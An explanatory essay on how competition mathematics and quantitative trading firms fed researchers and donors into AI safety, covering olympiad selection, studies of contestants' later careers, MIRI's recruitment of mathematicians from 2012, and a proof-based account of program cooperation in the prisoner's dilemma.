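# Competition mathematics and quantitative trading as sources of AI safety researchers and funders

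## Background on maths contests, trading firms and AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of its early researchers came to it through mathematics olympiads and summer maths camps. Some of its early donors made their money at quantitative trading firms, which recruit from much the same small population of young mathematicians that the olympiads identify. One of those donors was responsible for the field's largest funding shock, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022.

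### Contests and camps

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the yearly world contest in proof-based mathematics for school students. Romania hosted the first in 1959, with seven countries competing. In July 2026, Shanghai hosted 666 contestants in 117 teams, the most ever, according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the US team.

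Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), all under twenty and not yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours, and may not use calculators. The problems are difficult but stay within school mathematics, covering algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Each problem is worth seven points, and only a complete proof earns full marks. According to the IMO, only a few contestants a year score the maximum of 42, and in some years one or none.

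Students travel to the IMO as a team but work alone and win medals individually. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), the jury may not give medals to more than half the contestants unless two thirds of its members agree, and golds, silvers and bronzes must be in a ratio of about 1:2:3. With 666 contestants, that allows 333 medals, about 55 of them gold. An IMO medal in a researcher's biography therefore means they placed in roughly the top half of a highly selected group, and a gold means about the top twelfth.

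Each participating country may propose up to six problems with solutions, and the problems should be new to competitions. A committee in the host country shortlists the proposals, and the jury, made up mainly of team leaders, picks the final six. Contestants therefore know before opening the paper that every problem has a written solution and that the jury thinks a school student could solve it in the time allowed.

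Students reach the IMO through years of smaller contests. In the United States, about 300,000 students a year enter the MAA's first-round competitions, and six make the team. The best performers in the later rounds attend a national training camp, founded in 1974, that prepares them for olympiad problems. In 2015 the camp took 54 students for three weeks, according to the Simons Foundation's *Math Boot Camp Prepares U.S. Team for International Mathematical Olympiad* (2015).

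Two other contests come up often in the biographies of people in AI safety and trading. In the International Olympiad in Informatics, school students compete at designing and programming algorithms. Its *Regulations* (2024) normally limit each country to four contestants. The Putnam is a six-hour mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico. In December 2025, 4,335 students took part and the median score was 2 out of 120, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

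Some maths camps are not meant as contest training. Canada/USA Mathcamp, which began in 1993, brings 120 students together for five weeks each summer and offers more than a hundred courses, some on active areas of research. Each student plans a timetable with help from an adviser and can also take on a project with a mentor. Contest problems are one activity among many.

The entrance test shows most clearly how the camp differs from the contests. It has no time limit, and applicants may look things up. Mathcamp (2013) told applicants that correct answers alone would count for very little, and that in earlier years it had sometimes admitted people who could do only half the problems. Unlike any IMO paper, that year's test ended with an open question, on which the organisers invited partial results. Still, the camp and the contests draw on overlapping groups of teenagers. The 2013 application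 form asked for competition scores, and Mathcamp is also hard to get into, having lately offered places to 8% or fewer of its new applicants.

### What a trading firm does

A quantitative trading firm uses mathematical models to trade, mostly with its own money. It often acts as a market maker, quoting one price at which it will buy and another at which it will sell. Suppose it offers to buy a share for $99.98 and sell one for $100.02. If one customer sells to the firm and another buys from it, the firm keeps four cents, and both customers can trade immediately without having to find each other.

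Some customers know more than the firm does. Someone who has seen bad news coming will sell at $99.98, and if the price then falls to $98, the firm loses nearly two dollars, about what it earns from fifty ordinary pairs of trades. This is called adverse selection, which means that the people who accept an offer tend to know something that makes it a bad one for whoever made it. Byrne Hobart, who writes a finance newsletter, considers it central to market making. His *Understanding Jane Street* compares market making to selling insurance, with a small, steady income and an occasional very large loss. Jane Street, the trading firm he profiles, has also regularly bought some insurance of its own, in the form of options that pay out when markets crash.

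The margins are thin. Hobart gives the example of a client who wants to make a $30 million trade in an exchange-traded fund, a basket of securities that people can buy and sell as a single share. Jane Street charges 0.05%, or $15,000, and takes on the risk of pricing and hedging the trade badly. Such a business needs enormous volume, so it relies on computers, which can make mistakes very fast. As a warning, Hobart cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose new software accidentally triggered old code in 2012. The error turned 212 orders into four million and ruined the firm within hours.

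Quantitative trading firms want mathematicians because the work consists of estimating probabilities under time pressure and then checking one's own reasoning for the case that breaks it. Hobart remarks that a trading system is easier to run the more it "resembles a theorem instead of a recipe". Jane Street says that it hires researchers and traders for their "deep mathematical fluency", and describes itself in *What We Do* as "a firm of puzzle solvers". It gives interns half a day of brainteasers before deciding which of them to keep. Firms probably also want mathematicians because olympiads have already sorted hundreds of thousands of teenagers by how well they solve hard problems, and employers can see the results for free.

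The firms also fund competition mathematics. The MAA lists Jane Street as its top sponsor, followed by Citadel, then D. E. Shaw, with Hudson River Trading, Two Sigma and Susquehanna further down. All six are trading firms or quantitative investment funds. Jane Street is the exclusive sponsor of Canada's IMO team, according to the Canadian Mathematical Society's *Math Team Canada announced for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm in London, was the principal sponsor of the IMO in 2019, 2024 and 2025. It also funds a charity that offers up to fifty university scholarships a year to olympiad medallists.

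It is harder to establish how many olympiad alumni (people who reached a national or international final in mathematics, informatics or a science, with or without a medal) join these firms. In the Australian Maths Trust's *Jane Street partners with AMT to support Australia’s brightest maths minds*, a Jane Street representative says that "many" former students of the trust's programmes have joined the firm in Hong Kong. In the trust's *Optiver and AMT continue in partnership*, its director of olympiads says that "several" olympiad alumni hold key roles at Optiver, another trading firm. Both are press releases about a sponsorship deal, and neither includes a figure, so they are better evidence of where the firms want to recruit than of how many alumni join them.

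The other attraction is the pay. Hobart put starting compensation at Jane Street at up to $425,000 when the firm was much smaller. He cites earnings of $6.3 billion for the first half of 2020, whereas VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026) reports record net trading revenue of $39.6 billion for 2025. A mathematician in her twenties on that kind of salary has more money than she needs, and some people in this position began to ask what they should do with it.

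### AI safety and the groups around it

Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, was the first part of AI safety to attract mathematicians. One of the earliest organisations to work on it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. MIRI treated alignment largely as a mathematical problem, and from 2012 it looked for mathematicians to work on it.

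A community of people who wanted to reason better, about AI and most other things, grew up around the research organisation MIRI. They met and argued mainly on LessWrong, a web forum that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, started in 2009. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) came out of the same community and taught its ideas in workshops on how to form accurate beliefs and act on them. The same people were often involved in MIRI, LessWrong and CFAR.

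Effective altruism is a separate movement from AI safety, though many people belong to both. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Some choose a malaria charity and others choose AI safety. Many people who work on AI safety have no attachment to effective altruism.

One of the movement's early ideas was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income. A trader who starts on $425,000 and gives away half of it could pay two researchers $100,000 each. This would do more for research than becoming a researcher herself, assuming that she would be no better at it than either of them and that good researchers are available to hire.

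Traders and effective altruists also both use expected value to compare uncertain choices. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of winning $1,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $100. A trader who can buy that chance for $90 should usually take it, if she can afford to lose the $90. An effective altruist may do the same calculation with lives, counting a 1% chance of saving 10,000 people as equal to saving 100 people for certain.

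Arguments for funding AI safety have often combined a probability that nobody can measure with a very large number of lives at stake. The comparison with trading is weaker here, because a trader who keeps getting her probabilities wrong finds out by losing money, often within days, while a donor who misjudges the probability of an AI catastrophe may never find out.

### From 2012 to 2026

In 2012 five AI researchers and safety advocates founded SPARC, a free summer camp for mathematically strong school students (Davey, 2018, *Teaching Today’s AI Students To Be Tomorrow’s Ethical Leaders*). The Singularity Institute became MIRI early the next year. In 2016 and 2017 SPARC's instructors were teaching classes on machine learning and AI safety to teenagers, most of whom had won olympiads. The trading firm XTX Markets sponsored the IMO in 2019, and in 2023 it offered $10 million to develop an openly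 shared AI model that could win an IMO gold medal, though this money was for AI rather than AI safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022. In March 2024 the managers of its bankruptcy settled the sale of about two thirds of its shares in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, for $884 million. Jane Street was the second-largest buyer, investing close to $100 million rather than donating it. *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍* (桦林舞王, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, gives these sale figures and puts the paper gain on Jane Street's stake at more than fiftyfold. The IMO in the summer of 2026 was the largest ever held, and by then Jane Street was supporting both the American and the Canadian teams.

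The dates do not show how a teenager who was good at olympiad geometry came to work on AI alignment, or how a trader's bonus came to fund it. They also do not show what the contests, camps and firms were selecting for, or which people and kinds of research a field misses when it finds so many of its early members and donors through them.

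## What maths contests test and what their results predict

### A contest problem and its solution

In a typical short olympiad problem, contestants must decide whether the numbers from 1 to 100 can be written in a row so that any three neighbours add up to a prime number, and prove their answer.

Trying different rows does not help much, because there are far too many. A practised contestant looks for something that all the rows have in common, and with whole numbers it is natural to start with whether they are odd or even. Any three different numbers from the list add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the only even prime is 2, so the sum of any three neighbours would have to be odd.

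For any four neighbours *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, both *a* + *b* + *c* and *b* + *c* + *d* must be odd. The two sums share *b* and *c*, so *a* and *d* are either both odd or both even, and the pattern of odds and evens repeats every three places. Three numbers with an odd sum include either three odd numbers or exactly one. If all three are odd, every number in the row is odd. If only one is odd, the first 99 places hold 33 odd numbers, and the last place adds at most one more. A suitable row would therefore contain 33, 34 or 100 odd numbers. There are 50 odd numbers between 1 and 100, so no such row exists.

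The proof is easy to follow but much harder to find. Someone who has seen arguments about odd and even numbers before will probably try one within minutes, while an equally clever student who hasn't may spend an hour writing out rows. The contestant also has to work quickly and be fluent enough in proof to notice both cases, since a solution that overlooks one is incomplete. Unlike mathematicians working on an open question, contestants know that a solution exists and is usually short, so they have good reason to look for another idea when one fails.

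The problem comes from *Олимпиады* (*Olympiads*), a 2015 essay by Alexei Kanel-Belov, a Russian mathematician who helps run olympiads and signed the essay Белов (Belov). He gives it as an example of what he calls dead mathematics. He points out that the primes are decorative, because the solution uses only the fact that they are odd.

He prefers a problem that an olympiad committee rejected as "unnatural". A train travels 60 km in one hour, starting and finishing at a standstill, and the contestant must prove that at some moment it was speeding up or braking at a rate of at least 240 km/h². Suppose that it never did. Then its speed after *t* hours was always below 240*t* and, working backwards from the final stop, also below 240(1 − *t*). On a graph of speed against time, these two limits form a triangle with a base of one hour and a height of 120 km/h, and the train's speed stays below its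 sides. The area under the speed graph is the distance travelled, and the triangle's area is 60 km, so the train would have covered less than 60 km. A student who solves this has learned something about how acceleration, speed and distance are related.

Kanel-Belov thinks that juries avoid such problems because their difficulty is hard to predict. Whether a student solves one depends on what else they happen to have thought about. Artificial problems built from standard techniques are easier to grade and balance, but they favour students who have drilled those techniques. Organisers also rejected a problem about angles in a dodecahedron, a solid with twelve pentagonal faces, where the key step was to see that a cube fits inside it. He suspects that a gifted beginner might see the cube and a well-drilled contestant would not. This is the opinion of one experienced insider, who gives examples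 but no counts, but it implies that a contest score depends partly on the jury's taste.

Contestants learn more than techniques. In *Lessons from math olympiads*, Evan Chen, a former contestant who now teaches olympiad students, lists persistence and knowing when to abandon a problem, which he thinks students learn only by experience. Most contestants at the top level train themselves because their school teachers cannot help, so they must work out what to study next. They also learn to use ideas that nobody can define exactly. One technique, the probabilistic method, proves that an object exists by showing that a random choice has some chance of producing it. Chen's rule of thumb for when to try it is "if a monkey could find it", though he admits that the rule sometimes fails.

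### The argument over olympiads and research

Mathematicians often tell contestants that olympiads are very different from research. In a blog post, Chen agrees but asks people to stop saying so. Nobody, he writes, thinks less of a table tennis champion for not being world-class at tennis. He argues that people judge olympiads against research because researchers have claimed the word "maths" for their own work, which makes contests look like preparation for research and contestants who do something else look like failures. He says the American team's training camp used to have an unspoken rule that the smart alumni went into mathematical research and the others dropped out into software or finance.

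Chen defends olympiads on other grounds, arguing that they give teenagers something interesting and difficult to work on and friends who enjoy the same things. He quotes Richard Rusczyk, founder of the training company Art of Problem Solving, who said he would be very disappointed if all his students became mathematicians, because other professions need people who can solve hard problems too.

One commenter replied to Chen that society pays people to do research, not to solve problems with known answers against the clock. This commenter also thought that training brings diminishing returns and that contestants continue partly because it is familiar. Another said that olympiad students were the real snobs, who treated olympiad results as the truest measure of intelligence and kept to their own company. According to this commenter, the finance firms they had visited appealed to this attitude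 by promising work with "Smart People". Chen conceded that the elitism was a real problem and that the remark about research helps some students, such as those whose parents have told them to give up mathematics because of low contest scores.

Kanel-Belov's defence of olympiads is nearly the opposite of Chen's, which is willing to give up the connection with research. Kanel-Belov insists on that connection and wants working mathematicians back on the juries. He is answering critics who say olympiad success has little to do with a scientific career. Some even claim that no major scientist ever won an olympiad, and one teacher tried to talk pupils out of attending his maths circle by naming a famous mathematician who, the teacher said, had never competed.

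He replies first that well-known mathematicians are many times more common among former olympiad winners than among other people. His second reply is that problems such as money or family troubles can keep talented people from achieving much, so olympiad results may even be a better guide to original talent than later research is. The second reply is hard to test, because it can explain away any medalist who achieves little. The first is a claim about rates, and two economists have since collected the records needed to check it.

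### What IMO contestants went on to do

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They searched for them in a database of mathematics doctorates and another of mathematical publications and citations, with counts up to 2015. They expected some link between scores and later research but did not take it for granted, because research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, and mathematicians can consult books and colleagues.

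About 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics. After controlling for country and year, each extra point at the IMO was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. In 2000, a bronze medal required 11 points and a silver 21. That ten-point difference would correspond to a chance of a doctorate about ten percentage points higher and, if the percentages compound, about 30% more publications and 50% more citations.

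The third problem on each day is usually the hardest. In an appendix, Agarwal and Gaule report that each extra point on these problems was associated with a 1.3 percentage point rise in the chance of earning a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for a point on the others. If contests measured only drill, the problems that are hardest to prepare for would probably predict less. Still, score, country and year together account for only about 14% of the variation in how much contestants later publish.

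In the same study, gold medalists were fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments. This comparison is much more demanding than one with the general public. But only about nine of the 4,710 contestants (about 0.2%) won a Fields Medal, so a few more or fewer winners would have changed the ratio a good deal. The medal also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who start early.

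The link was weaker for contestants from poorer countries. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to earn a mathematics doctorate. Agarwal and Gaule report that the low-income group also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations, but these figures treat differences in logarithms as percentages. An exact conversion gives about 29% and 43%. The gap did not seem to come from medalists moving into other academic subjects, or into industry jobs that could be traced online.

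The study does not establish what caused this. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and a graduate who needs money may not be able to afford an academic career. Students in poorer countries may also train harder for the IMO, so the same score would reflect less ability, although richer countries probably have better training. The result gives some support to Kanel-Belov's point about life getting in the way. It also means that a score does not predict much by itself, because what a talented eighteen-year-old goes on to do depends on who offers her a place to study.

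### How many succeed and how many a medal misses

In a later paper, *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) compiled the results of 37,244 contestants from 1959 to 2022 in the five oldest international olympiads, which cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. They then listed the winners of more than 120 scientific prizes, including the Nobel Prizes, the Fields Medal and the Turing Award in computing, and checked by hand which of the winners since 2010 had competed in an olympiad.

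Former contestants had won 107 of the 2,124 awards, or 5%. IMO contestants accounted for 82% of these and had won 12.6% of the mathematics awards, which is rounded to 13% in the paper's summary. According to the summary, about one in 50 IMO gold medalists wins a major prize, 40 times the rate for undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper's more exact figure is one in 56, which makes the ratio somewhat smaller. The rate for IMO silver medalists was about one in 150.

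The comparison with universities overstates the medalists' advantage, because Agarwal and colleagues counted undergraduates in all subjects, including those such as history and law whose students were unlikely to win a physics prize. The comparison with holders of mathematics doctorates, based on Fields Medals, is fairer and also heavily favours the medalists. Kanel-Belov was therefore right about the rates, and Chen conceded more to the critics than he needed to when he wrote that contests and research are "not so correlated".

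IMO gold medalists win major prizes at a high rate, about one in 56, but most of the awards went to people who had never competed in one of these olympiads. If 5% of the 2,124 awards went to olympiad contestants, a committee that had considered only contestants would have missed the other 2,017. Even in mathematics, it would have missed 87%.

The paper compares about 21,000 medalists with about 813,000 former undergraduates of ten leading universities. Medalists won prizes at more than ten times the undergraduates' rate, but there are so few medalists that the figures imply fewer than 60 prize winners among them and nearly 200 among the undergraduates. The teacher and Kanel-Belov were therefore not really disagreeing, since the teacher named a mathematician whom selecting by olympiad medals would miss, and Kanel-Belov answered with the success rate of olympiad winners.

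The share of medalists who go on to succeed depends on what counts as success. Almost no gold medalists win a major prize, though many presumably become good researchers. A doctorate is a lower standard. Agarwal and colleagues searched for the top 100 scorers at each of the five olympiads in 2000 and found that 58% had a doctorate, compared with about 1% of the American population. The share was 65% for mathematics and 46% for informatics. They counted anyone they could not trace as having no doctorate, so the true figures may be higher, although they also counted law degrees as doctorates.

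The number of people a medal filter misses is uncertain too. Many of the prize winners were teenagers when olympiads were small, with about 345 contestants across all subjects in 1985, compared with 1,800 in 2022. Medalists' share of prizes should grow as younger scientists reach the age for prizes. Agarwal and Gaule (2026), in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, cite a 2025 revision of the study in which medalists account for roughly 10% of the most prestigious science prizes, though this may refer to a different list of prizes. The studies also count only people who reached an international olympiad, so someone who came seventh in a country that sends six students is grouped with everyone else.

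Even allowing for all this, a large majority of prize winners had no international olympiad record. That matters little for a camp with thirty places, because its organisers cannot interview every clever teenager and a list of medalists is an easy and good place to start. It matters far more to a whole research field, which can search widely and loses important work each time it overlooks someone who would have done it.

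### Whether contests train people or only find them

None of these numbers shows that olympiads made anyone a better scientist. Years of hard problems may improve a teenager's thinking, or the contests may only identify people who would have done well anyway. The medal itself might also help, by giving its winner confidence or a place at a better university.

Agarwal and Gaule tested the effect of the medal by comparing contestants just above a medal cutoff with those just below it. These contestants are nearly equal in ability, and nobody knows the cutoffs during the contest, so which side they land on is close to luck. Those just above were 1.4 percentage points more likely to earn a mathematics doctorate, but the standard error was 2.5 points, so the result is indistinguishable from zero and too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of training,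 because contestants on both sides had trained for years.

The best evidence on training comes from an experiment. Agarwal and Gaule recruited 620 students from 44 countries through national olympiad organisations and gave a random selection of them a place on an 18-week online course in combinatorics. The others received equivalent materials to study alone. Students given a place scored 0.16 standard deviations higher in an exam at the end, a small gain, but roughly half of them had barely taken part and only 15% stayed fully engaged throughout. Agarwal and Gaule estimate a gain of 0.66 standard deviations for the fully engaged students.

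Thirty-nine of the students later competed at the IMO. Those who had been offered the course did substantially better on the combinatorics problems and no better on the rest. With so few students, this is only weak evidence that they had learned combinatorics without becoming better problem solvers in general. An olympiad score therefore partly measures a student's training, which would make it a less fair way to compare the talent of students with different access to coaching. The experiment cannot yet show whether such a course improves anyone's research twenty years later.

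There is some evidence that mentors change their students' careers. The economist Calaway studied American mathematics teachers who run clubs and competitions, and concluded that these teachers cause strong students to win honours, attend selective universities and go into scientific and technical careers. But a good mentor notices talented students as well as teaching them, and a student whose teacher encourages them to apply to a better university may gain a great deal without getting any better at mathematics.

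Agarwal and Gaule founded the Global Talent Fund, the non-profit that ran the experiment, and they recommend using olympiad results to award scholarships. They have also published plenty of results that complicate the case for olympiads, so this is no reason to dismiss their work, but it would be useful for someone else to repeat it.

### Fields without prizes

Nobody can yet repeat the prize count for AI safety because the field is too young. It has few prizes and few complete careers, and researchers still disagree about which of its results matter. Prize counts are an uneven measure even in older sciences. *The “Missing Nobels”* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) ranked the 99 most prestigious scientific prizes and found that half of them began after 1980 and some fields have many more than others. Mathematics also suits this kind of study unusually well, because the contest and the career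 are in the same subject and mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct.

The link between olympiads and prizes does not hold in every science. Agarwal and colleagues found that former biology olympiad contestants had won no prizes and former chemistry contestants only one. They suggest that success in other sciences may depend more on laboratories and luck, but doubt that this explains everything, since IMO contestants won 11 prizes outside mathematics. Former physics olympiad contestants won only nine across all fields. Gold medalists in informatics, the olympiad closest to AI, won prizes at about 17 times the rate of undergraduates from the leading universities, so contest results probably predict something about AI research.

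Success stories are weaker evidence. The paper mentions that Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, all members of OpenAI's founding team, took part in olympiads. Such examples leave out the olympiad contestants who tried AI research and achieved little, and the successful researchers who never entered a contest. Without counts of both groups, nobody can calculate a success rate for medalists in AI safety or say how many good researchers would be missed by selecting for medals.

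A tentative guess is that contest results predict performance best in work that most closely resembles mathematics, where questions are precise and a proof can settle them. They probably predict less about performance in experiments on AI systems or in policy work, and even less where the main difficulty is deciding what to ask. MIRI took a mathematical approach to alignment, so it had a better reason than most organisations in the field to look for researchers among people who were good at contests.

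## How MIRI recruited mathematicians from 2012

### Two plans for finding mathematicians

In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until early 2013), posted two recruiting plans on LessWrong. The institute hoped to host a team working on Friendly AI, its term for an AI that has humane values and keeps them as it improves itself. Muehlhauser expected the team to need a lot of new mathematics. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he wrote that its members should be highly intelligent and especially good at maths, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level".

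Recruits also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and so committed to reducing the risk from AI that neither a hedge fund nor Google could lure them away. Muehlhauser admitted that almost nobody might qualify, so the institute would have to train people who met only some of the requirements. He thought mathematical ability was the hardest of these traits to change, so he proposed starting with people who had it, teaching them about AI risk and rationality, and concentrating on the few who became deeply committed. The most altruistic and dependable of those would get a three-month trial.

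The plan works only if it is easier to make talented mathematicians care about AI risk than to teach mathematics to people who already care. Muehlhauser gave no evidence for this, and he named commitment as the requirement that left so few candidates. The plan would screen out highly committed people with modest maths scores before the institute had assessed their commitment.

The other plan, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (Muehlhauser, 2012), gives three reasons for seeking young people: they are more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, they have not yet settled into careers and status games, and they are better at inventing new mathematics because the mind declines with age. Muehlhauser hoped to reach them through the summer camp SPARC and HPMOR, a Harry Potter fan fiction by Yudkowsky.

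Readers questioned the claim about age. One summarised a 1988 review in which the psychologist Dean Simonton reported that mathematicians produce most in their late twenties or early thirties, although the average quality of their contributions hardly changes with age. The same reader also recalled once citing other studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive. Even Simonton's figures better support hiring postdocs than courting sixteen-year-olds. Openness to radical ideas also has a drawback, since a student who quickly accepts an unusual argument may be slower to notice its flaws.

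A twenty-year-old mathematics student wrote in to ask how to find out whether they could become a researcher and which textbooks to read. Another reader suggested that the institute publish a reading list, saying that Yudkowsky might be able to write one in an hour and that it could do as much good as SPARC.

### The argument over medals

A commenter who had won a medal at an international science olympiad asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" The commenter accepted that the IMO selects for intelligence and creativity but saw no reason to expect its medalists to be altruistic. Two of the commenter's former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". The commenter added that there would be fewer than 500 medalists a year to recruit from, and that companies were looking for the same people.

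Other medalists had different experiences with company recruiters. An IMO gold medalist had received no calls or emails in twenty years about jobs needing mathematical talent. But an informatics olympiad silver medalist had heard from firms throughout university, mostly quantitative finance companies and technology start-ups, and thought friendships formed at contests were part of the reason. Muehlhauser's worry about hedge funds was therefore reasonable, at least for contestants who could program.

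The main defence of contests came from a commenter who had helped select SPARC's students. The commenter wrote that contests miss many equally clever people but produce "fewer false positives by far" than nearly every other sign available before someone starts doing research. A false positive here is someone who looks talented on paper but turns out not to be. Prize counts that Agarwal and colleagues published years later fit both parts of the claim.

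Muehlhauser pointed out that he had written about medalist-level ability and had not required a medal. He asked whether anyone knew a better predictor of raw mathematical ability than the IMO, the Putnam or a perfect maths score at an early age on the SAT, the American university admissions test. One reader suggested original research. Another replied that few teenagers have the chance to do any, and that members of graduate admissions committees thought most teenage research was bad. When a school student's project succeeds, an adviser has often chosen the problem and planned the approach, so it is hard to tell whose ability it reflects. Contests are at least standardised and open to far more students.

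Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, offered the simpler explanation that the institute was interested in medals because Paul Christiano, then one of its research associates, had won an IMO silver. The institute replied that "we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul".

Several commenters worried that contests were too narrow. They argued that IMO winners had spent years on problems designed to have solutions, and would need years more of ordinary mathematical training before they could do research. A young mathematician suggested hiring average mathematicians who met the other requirements, because a new theory needs a few people with original ideas and many who can develop them. Another reader thought mathematicians were the wrong people to recruit, arguing that the Wright brothers had needed a wind tunnel more than advanced mathematics and that whoever built a general AI would probably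 resemble them.

The institute seemed to want one philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky, with a team of mathematicians around him. One commenter asked who would then catch the philosopher's mistakes. This was a serious problem for the plan, because a mathematician can check a proof without noticing that it answers the wrong question. Muehlhauser said he was writing a follow-up to address the commenter's points.

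### Why MIRI chose mathematics

The institute held a week-long trial workshop in November 2012, where four researchers found a new way around the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. Their system assigns probabilities to its own sentences and can describe those probabilities almost exactly. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a draft of their paper within hours of its appearing online.

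MIRI (2013) explained in its plan for the year that mathematicians can quickly understand a clearly stated problem and may work on it for pleasure, whether or not they worry about AI. Research on strategy, by contrast, depends on assumptions about AI that many academics reject, and few people could do it well. In early 2013 MIRI therefore moved most of its effort into mathematics. By then CFAR had taken over its rationality training, and another organisation had bought its annual conference. A small workshop cost about $5,000, so MIRI could watch many people work before hiring anyone.

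Muehlhauser gave another reason in October 2013, at a meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky had called the meeting because he and two AI researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad. Muehlhauser told them that technical problems attracted "higher-g thinkers" (*g* is psychologists' symbol for general intelligence) and that he wanted these people to think about strategy as well. Steinhardt replied that this was too simple, because people have different skills and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

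They disagreed partly about how to make an AI safe. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other methods, but he wanted to design a safe system from the ground up, as engineers do with autopilot software. Steinhardt thought developers could add safety later in the process, given enough technical research. Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody understood the inner workings of its vision system. In MIRI's view, the theory had to come early, and mathematicians were the obvious people to develop it. If Steinhardt and Amodei were right, the field also needed people who could experiment on learning systems, and maths contests are a poor way to find them.

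### The workshops of 2013

MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes five workshops. Twelve people attended the three-week April workshop, though only five could stay throughout. They tried as many problems as possible, partly to learn which ones they could make progress on and who was good at them. Eight people met for a week in July and made less progress per day than the April group. Eleven worked on decision theory in September, and eleven met in Oxford in November to study how an AI could reason about itself. Thirteen continued that work in December and wrote up the results in seven technical reports.

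Thirty-five researchers attended, some more than once. Fifteen had PhDs, nine in mathematics and four in computer science. Three of the 35 were women. Three were assistant professors or more senior academics, and most of the others were graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers. MIRI published their degrees but not their contest results, so these figures don't show how many had reached the IMO level that Muehlhauser had asked for the year before.

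MIRI opened an application form in June 2013 and received 227 serious applications by the end of the year. It had not yet decided on 47 of them. Of the other 180, it considered 60 promising, and 23 of those applicants attended a workshop that year. MIRI had had little or no previous contact with about half of the 23.

In March 2014 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI had hired two of the year's participants, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, to work full-time on Friendly AI. Until then Yudkowsky had been its only full-time researcher. The workshops also included people who had not used the form, so two hires from 227 applications would not be an accurate hiring rate. Fallenstein's ideas were already under discussion in April, two months before the form opened.

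### Programs that cooperate by proof

One result from the April workshop shows the sort of problem MIRI was giving these recruits. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

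Now suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing. One possible program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would cooperate and neither could gain by defecting, but a trivial difference, such as a renamed variable, would make both defect. Workshop participants built on earlier work by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire to find a less fragile way to cooperate. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the resulting paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, among the outcomes for April.

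A program could search for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. When two such programs, A and B, play each other, their decisions seem circular, because A will cooperate if it can prove that B will, and B will cooperate if it can prove that A will. Mutual defection looks as consistent with these rules as mutual cooperation.

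In 1955, Martin Löb published a theorem about formal systems such as ordinary arithmetic, in which proofs follow fixed rules. He showed that if such a system can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself.

Let *P* be the statement that A and B both cooperate, and suppose that *P* is provable. Then there is a proof that B cooperates, so A finds it and cooperates. Likewise, B finds a proof that A cooperates, and cooperates too. Hence, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The system can prove this implication itself, because the argument uses only the programs' code and basic facts about proofs. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *P*. So A and B each find a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

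Löb's theorem seems suspect because it appears to derive *P* from only a proof that *P* is true if it is provable. The theorem's own proof uses a self-referential sentence *L*, "if *L* is provable, then *P* is true", which logicians can construct by a method due to Kurt Gödel.

Suppose *L* is provable. The system can then prove what *L* states, and by checking the proof it can also prove that *L* is provable. Together these give a proof of *P*. The system already has "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", so *P* is true. This shows that if *L* is provable, *P* is true, which is what *L* states. The system has therefore proved *L*, and *P* follows.

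The cooperating program is hard to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, it finds no proof of cooperation, assuming that nothing false can be proved in arithmetic, so it defects. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 3 points instead of 2. The argument above also assumes that the programs can search for as long as they need. Real programs have to stop at some point, and it takes more work to show that they still cooperate.

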